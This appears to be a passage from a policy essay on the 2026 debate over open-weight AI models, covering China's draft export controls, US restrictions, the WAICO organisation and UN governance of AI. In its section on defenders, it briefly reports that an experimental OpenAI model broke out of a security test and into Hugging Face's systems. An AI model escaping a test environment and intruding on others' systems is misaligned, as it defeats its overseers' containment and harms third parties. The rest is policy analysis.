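American policy is less consistent. The Department of Energy promotes open models through its Genesis Open Models Initiative. In July 2026, the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. Forkast reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also accused Moonshot of secretly training Kimi K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable. These complaints concern how Moonshot built the model and would apply equally if its weights were secret. On open weights themselves, Mozilla's September edition says Washington "debated a ban and declined it".

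On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreigner could use two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it temporarily disabled both models for all its customers, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). Such an order works because a company controls access to the model. It would do little about a Chinese model that people had already downloaded.

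Some American analysts therefore want the United States to compete. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that a ban would leave the rest of the world relying on Chinese models with weaker safeguards. Hedlin proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet performance and safety standards. The proposal depends on researchers finding safeguards that users cannot remove, and nobody has yet demonstrated such safeguards for a leading model.

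Open release began as a largely Western practice. Every 2023 entry in a timeline of important open-weight models in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) came from Meta or Mistral. Mistral published the weights of its Large 4 in October 2026, and Amazon released the open-weight model Ergo in December. The misuse argument also applies to these releases, though less strongly to Ergo, which Raschka found to be 177 days behind the best closed models, almost twice the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

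### Whether open models add to the risk

Defenders of open release reply that a release should be judged by the risk it adds. They argue that criminals can already use closed models, ordinary hacking tools and existing open models, so a new release does harm only if it lets them do something they could not do before. Moonshot reasons this way. It told reporters that it aims not to publish weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It also said that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

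The added risk from an open model depends heavily on which version of the closed models it is compared with. AISI and CAISI tested the American models without the safeguards that monitor requests and block some of them, to measure what the models could do at their best. The public gets those models with the safeguards on, which keeps criminals from using their full abilities. An open model that is six months behind may therefore still be the best hacking tool a criminal can get.

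Moonshot's standard would also let open models become more dangerous for as long as closed ones do, because it lets developers release models as capable as closed ones were three months earlier. A stricter rule would compare each release with the best open model already available. By Moonshot's figures, K3.1 Pro meets that rule too, but only because of the filtering. DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same hacking test, above the released version of K3.1 Pro and below the unfiltered one.

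Open models also help defenders. In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and into Hugging Face's systems. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that when Hugging Face investigated, commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead. The attacker was a closed model, and safeguards against misuse had hindered the victim. Academics who study attacks have a similar problem, because companies seldom give them special access. AISI also needs open weights for some of its safety research.

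One good example does not show that defenders gain more than attackers overall. AISI thinks the gap between closed and open models matters partly because it gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar abilities spread without safeguards. This delay helps a large software company with access to the best closed models, but a public hospital in a poor country, with old software and no security staff, may not have installed the fixes by the time an equivalent open model appears. The countries that China wants to help could be among those most exposed to misuse, although they would also gain more from a free tool for checking old software.

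Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that American restrictions would keep capable models from spreading. "What's the alternative?" he asked Hall. His argument is persuasive against a ban by the United States alone, since Chinese companies make most of the capable open models, but it is weaker against a limit that China also accepted.

Restriction also hurts poorer countries, as Anthropic's shutdown in June illustrates. A ministry that had built its nurses' assistant on Fable 5 would have lost the service overnight because of an American order unrelated to it, while a ministry running its own copy of an open model would have kept its service. Misuse is a reason to test powerful models before release and perhaps to withhold some of them, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold the small models that most people download.

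### How far China's texts answer the objection

China acknowledges that AI can be misused. Besides the safety measures already described, it used the 2023 Initiative to call for a testing system based on risk levels. Chinese officials can therefore say, with some justification, that they want both openness and safety.

Testing before release is also the right place to start, because developers lose full control of a model once they publish it. But China's texts do not say what test result should stop a developer from publishing a model, who would decide, or what anyone should do if a dangerous ability is discovered after thousands of people have downloaded the weights. International police work might catch some of the people who misuse a model, but it would not remove the model. Moonshot's one-sentence rule on what not to publish is more specific than anything China has proposed at the UN.

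The Chinese government went further at home in October 2026, when it published draft export controls. AsiaOne reported that they would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws. Preventing misuse was only one of the motives. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) cites Chinese analysts who said that the wider list, which also covers solar technology, would prevent "the outflow of core technologies". The draft is clearest about dedicated hacking tools. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a general coding model that is also good at exploiting flaws, so whether the controls covered it would depend largely on whether officials treated publishing such a model as an export.

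## Whether China will keep its models open and which body will set the rules

Developing countries can rely on Chinese open models only as long as Chinese companies keep publishing them. In 2026 it became clear that Beijing was at least considering limits. China also founded its own AI organisation that year, while still calling the UN the main channel for governing AI.

### The July meetings and Xi's speech

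In early July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had spent the past month discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced AI models. The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai attended. Two of Reuters' three anonymous sources said the talks covered both open and closed models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The officials had not decided how far any limits would reach, and might apply them only to future models.

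Neither the ministry nor the companies answered Reuters' questions, but the account fits what China was doing in public. In April the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China. In May a group of Chinese legal experts proposed three tiers for open-source AI, and an official journal of the Supreme People's Court printed a summary. Developers of basic tools would only file a notice, developers of more advanced technology would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay unpublished or inside China.

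Two of the sources said that Chinese officials were deeply worried about Anthropic's Mythos, especially that the United States might use it against China. That worry is mainly a reason for China to build a similar model, but a government that had one might hesitate to let a company release it openly. Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, said that as open models approach the abilities of Mythos, China "may make the same calculation as the US" and find them too dangerous to release (Shen (2026), in *China weighs open-weight AI’s security risks against national tech innovation strategy*).

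On 17 July, little more than a week after the Reuters report, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took this as a decision for open weights. Webster (2026) disagreed in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, noting that the second of Xi's four views on AI was a call to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". Xi closed with a warning about loss of control. The words "open source and openness" date from a Chinese AI plan of 2017, before large language models existed, so repeating them in 2026 does not show a new commitment to publishing weights. Webster concluded that the government wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them.

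Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change Beijing's mind about open models, because the state already monitors the Chinese internet closely and the best models need hardware worth millions of dollars. He finds a cyber threat to China's own interests a more plausible trigger. For now, open models help Chinese companies attract attention, investors and staff, and they suit firms that lack the chips to serve many users while training their next model. Some of these benefits could fade, however. A company that has plenty of chips, and whose investors want profits, has less reason to give its best work away.

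### The October export rules

The draft export controls of 16 October 2026 are the closest China has come to a decision. They probably grew out of the meetings that Reuters described. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, wrote that officials began drafting the controls in the first half of the year and revised them after hearing companies' concerns. Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) republished the post.

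The draft would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In answers published by the state news agency Xinhua (2026), the commerce ministry treated publishing a model as a form of export, but companies that release AI technology as open source would get an automatic licence, in most cases as soon as they applied.

| What a Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
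|---|---|
| Leaves weights online that are already public | Not controlled |
| Publishes the weights of a new restricted model | Automatic licence |
| Sells foreigners access through an API, website or app | Not an export of technology |
| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Export, but can qualify for an automatic licence |
| Installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Export that needs a licence |
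| Exports a model trained on China's "core data" | Banned |

The last row comes from ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). "Core data" is a category in Chinese law for the data that matter most to national security. Models trained on "important data", the category below it, would need a licence whatever their size.

The draft rules mainly target the largest models. Caixin (财新网, 2026) reported that the restrictions would apply to models with more than 2 trillion parameters. Yuyuan Tantian also mentioned thresholds of 10²⁶ calculations and of performance among the world's top ten. Kimi K3 exceeds the size limit, but its weights were public before the draft appeared. The small models that most people download are far below the limit. The ranking is an odd test for a licence, since a model can drop out of the top ten when competitors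 improve. It suggests that Beijing wants a say over whichever Chinese models are best at the time.

Little would change for the health ministry that wants an assistant for its nurses if it downloaded a published model or paid for access online. But if it asked a Chinese company to install an unpublished restricted model on the ministry's own servers, the company would have to ask officials in Beijing for permission. Such an installation best combines expert support with local control of patients' data.

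The draft is much milder than the July report suggested, at least for open models, but it would still require a licence, even if an automatic one. The Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) has required exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October, although the rules are not yet final, so officials can now learn of such transfers in advance. The ministry said it would remove outdated technologies from the list, and presumably it can add new ones too. Technologies on the banned part of the list cannot be licensed. These include AI that generates malicious code on its own, so a company might be unable to publish a future model if officials decided it was good enough at hacking to belong in this category.

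Officials describe the revision as routine, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke argues more convincingly in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply of open models, though it is not doing so.

Yuyuan Tantian's post also defended open weights on safety grounds. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, but testing one for danger takes far fewer, so publishing weights lets universities and governments in many countries check a model for themselves. This is true, but the post is more interesting as a sign of official opinion, because a state-affiliated account explained export controls partly by praising open release.

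### What the companies did next

Yuyuan Tantian reported in a post on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another leading Chinese AI company, had already registered and completed open releases and foreign licensing. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters. The Next Web had not independently verified the post.

Moonshot provided better evidence when it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, more than two weeks after the registration requirement took effect. This was the obvious release for Beijing to block if it had wanted to stop open releases of leading models in the autumn of 2026.

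Alibaba, by contrast, did not release the weights of Qwen4-Max, its new flagship model. It launched the model in mid-November and said it rivalled the best from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. Commercial motives explain the decision to keep the weights closed well enough without state influence, even though Alibaba had been at the meetings with the commerce ministry. The company had also kept earlier Max models closed, while publishing many smaller Qwen models, and its large cloud business profits when customers pay for access.

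Alibaba's decision not to publish Qwen4-Max weakens the claim that China shares its best AI with everyone. In late 2026, a country that relied on Chinese open models could still get one of the strongest from Moonshot, but its access depended on the choices of a few companies as well as on Beijing's. If other companies also published only their smaller models, most current users would lose little, but universities and governments that wanted to study or adapt the most capable systems would lose much more.

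### The UN's bodies and WAICO

None of the bodies now competing to govern AI can set binding rules for the whole world, so any such rules would have to come from governments. The General Assembly created two of these bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses research on AI's risks and benefits. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a regular meeting where governments discuss policy with companies, researchers and others. China backed both in its 2025 Action Plan.

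On 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. It will be an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. The signatories pledged to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, and the stated aims are to promote international cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair" (*29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). Guterres attended the signing.

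Of the 29 founding members, twelve are Asian and ten are African, and the rest include Russia, Serbia, Belarus, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela (Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia were among the Asian signatories, and no European Union member signed. By 19 August the total had risen to 38, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. The official Chinese accounts give only the original figure. A state that signs such an agreement is not usually bound by it until it ratifies, which China reportedly did in November.

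Unlike the Group of Friends, WAICO is based on a treaty, so it can become a lasting institution hosted by the Chinese government.

At a briefing at UN headquarters on 31 July, Fu Cong told representatives of more than 70 countries and organisations that WAICO would complement the UN's work. He listed its tasks as capacity building, policy dialogue, technical cooperation and applications of AI, and said any country could join. Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy on technology, was friendly but more guarded. "I think the UN should remain the inclusive home for AI governance," he said, according to China Daily (2026).

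Developing countries at the briefing were more interested in what they would get. Pakistan's ambassador said they needed data, computing power and models they could adapt, as well as finished products. Moses Jeres of Zambia's UN mission said that computing power was still the main constraint for most African countries and that the promises China made in Shanghai about access to it were "of real consequence". In their reported remarks, neither man suggested that countries had to choose between WAICO and the UN.

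### The BRICS summit and the American response

Xi promoted WAICO again on 12 September at the New Delhi summit of BRICS, a group of eleven large emerging economies, and invited the other members to join. At least three of them, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, had already signed. The next day he proposed a Chinese-led community for open-source AI that would offer seminars, training courses, and support for developing and using large language models. Euronews' *China's Xi Jinping proposes BRICS 'open-source AI zone'* (2026) translated the proposal as a "zone", which sounds more like a bloc with borders than "community" does.

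The summit's joint declaration did not mention the proposal. Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs*, took this to mean that Xi had not persuaded the other members. The omission is weak evidence of that, because the leaders issued the declaration on Saturday, the day before Xi made the proposal, and diplomats usually settle such texts beforehand. It is unclear whether China asked for a mention. The declaration did call for cooperation on access to AI resources, provided that AI was safe, secure, inclusive and reliable. This position is close to the compromise that the General Assembly reached in 2024.

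The United States objects to both forums. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected centralised international control of AI. In February 2026 the United States voted against the Scientific Panel's members. The vote had little practical effect, but it left the UN without the support of the country with the strongest AI companies.

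Washington may have responded to WAICO by asking countries to take sides. Stanciuc reported that in August American officials were drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps. The American camp is presumably Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on supply chains for chips and AI. The letter was still a draft on 19 August, and there is no public confirmation that the United States sent it. The draft is evidence of what some officials wanted, but not yet of American policy.

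Beijing and Washington can still deal with each other directly. In September 2026, the month President Donald Trump and Xi met, they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They had already agreed that humans should control decisions about nuclear weapons. This is sensible for two countries that could badly harm each other by mistake, but it leaves out everyone else. If the two come to settle the most dangerous questions between themselves, the UN and WAICO may be left mainly with development.

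### A complement to the UN or a rival bloc

There is good evidence that WAICO complements the UN. Its members commit to the purposes of the UN Charter, and China lets any country join. Guterres attended the signing of its agreement, which he is unlikely to have done if he regarded it as an attack on the UN. The UN also has little money for capacity building. The General Assembly's 2024 resolution on the subject created no fund, so a body that paid for training and computing power would fill a gap. WAICO looks less like an anti-American alliance because its members include Brazil and Indonesia, which have many reasons to stay on good terms with Washington.

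The strongest evidence for the other view comes from the Chinese commerce ministry. In its October answers on export controls, it promised "more convenience and support" for exports of technology that WAICO members need for joint projects in capacity building, technology sharing and rule-making. If the final rules include this promise, countries that join WAICO will find it easier to get controlled Chinese technology than those that stay out. China's 2023 Initiative condemned "exclusive groups" in AI. Any country may join WAICO, but easier access for members could still put pressure on countries that don't join.

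The mention of making rules also matters because common standards for testing or importing AI, unlike training courses in Shanghai, might compete with the UN, especially if 38 or more countries adopted them before the General Assembly had agreed on anything. Fu did not mention rule-making when he described WAICO's work to diplomats in New York, though the founding agreement does refer to global governance.

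According to Stanciuc, the organisation reflects a doctrine that China calls "digital sovereignty", the right of each country to choose its own path in digital technology. China set out the doctrine in a position paper on 23 July. It appeals to governments that dislike American pressure and to those that want no outside criticism of how they use AI on their own citizens. But China took the paper to a UN meeting on digital security in New York, so it is also trying to shape UN rules from within.

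China seems to be working through the UN while also building its own organisation, WAICO. It benefits from the UN because developing countries have most of the votes there, and WAICO gives it an alternative if the UN moves slowly or in a direction China dislikes. So far WAICO has done too little to threaten the UN. The American letter, if Washington sent it, could help turn WAICO into the bloc the letter was meant to prevent, because countries that wanted both Chinese training and American chips would have to give up one.

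On 23 November 2026 Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. The deadline may show how serious China is about the "main channel". American opposition alone could defeat the plan. Independent oversight would be awkward for China as well, since inspectors might want to examine Chinese models before their release and ask how the state uses them. China could support the framework and leave WAICO to train people and build infrastructure. If it instead settled its standards with WAICO's members first and brought the finished text to the UN, the American suspicion would look much better founded.
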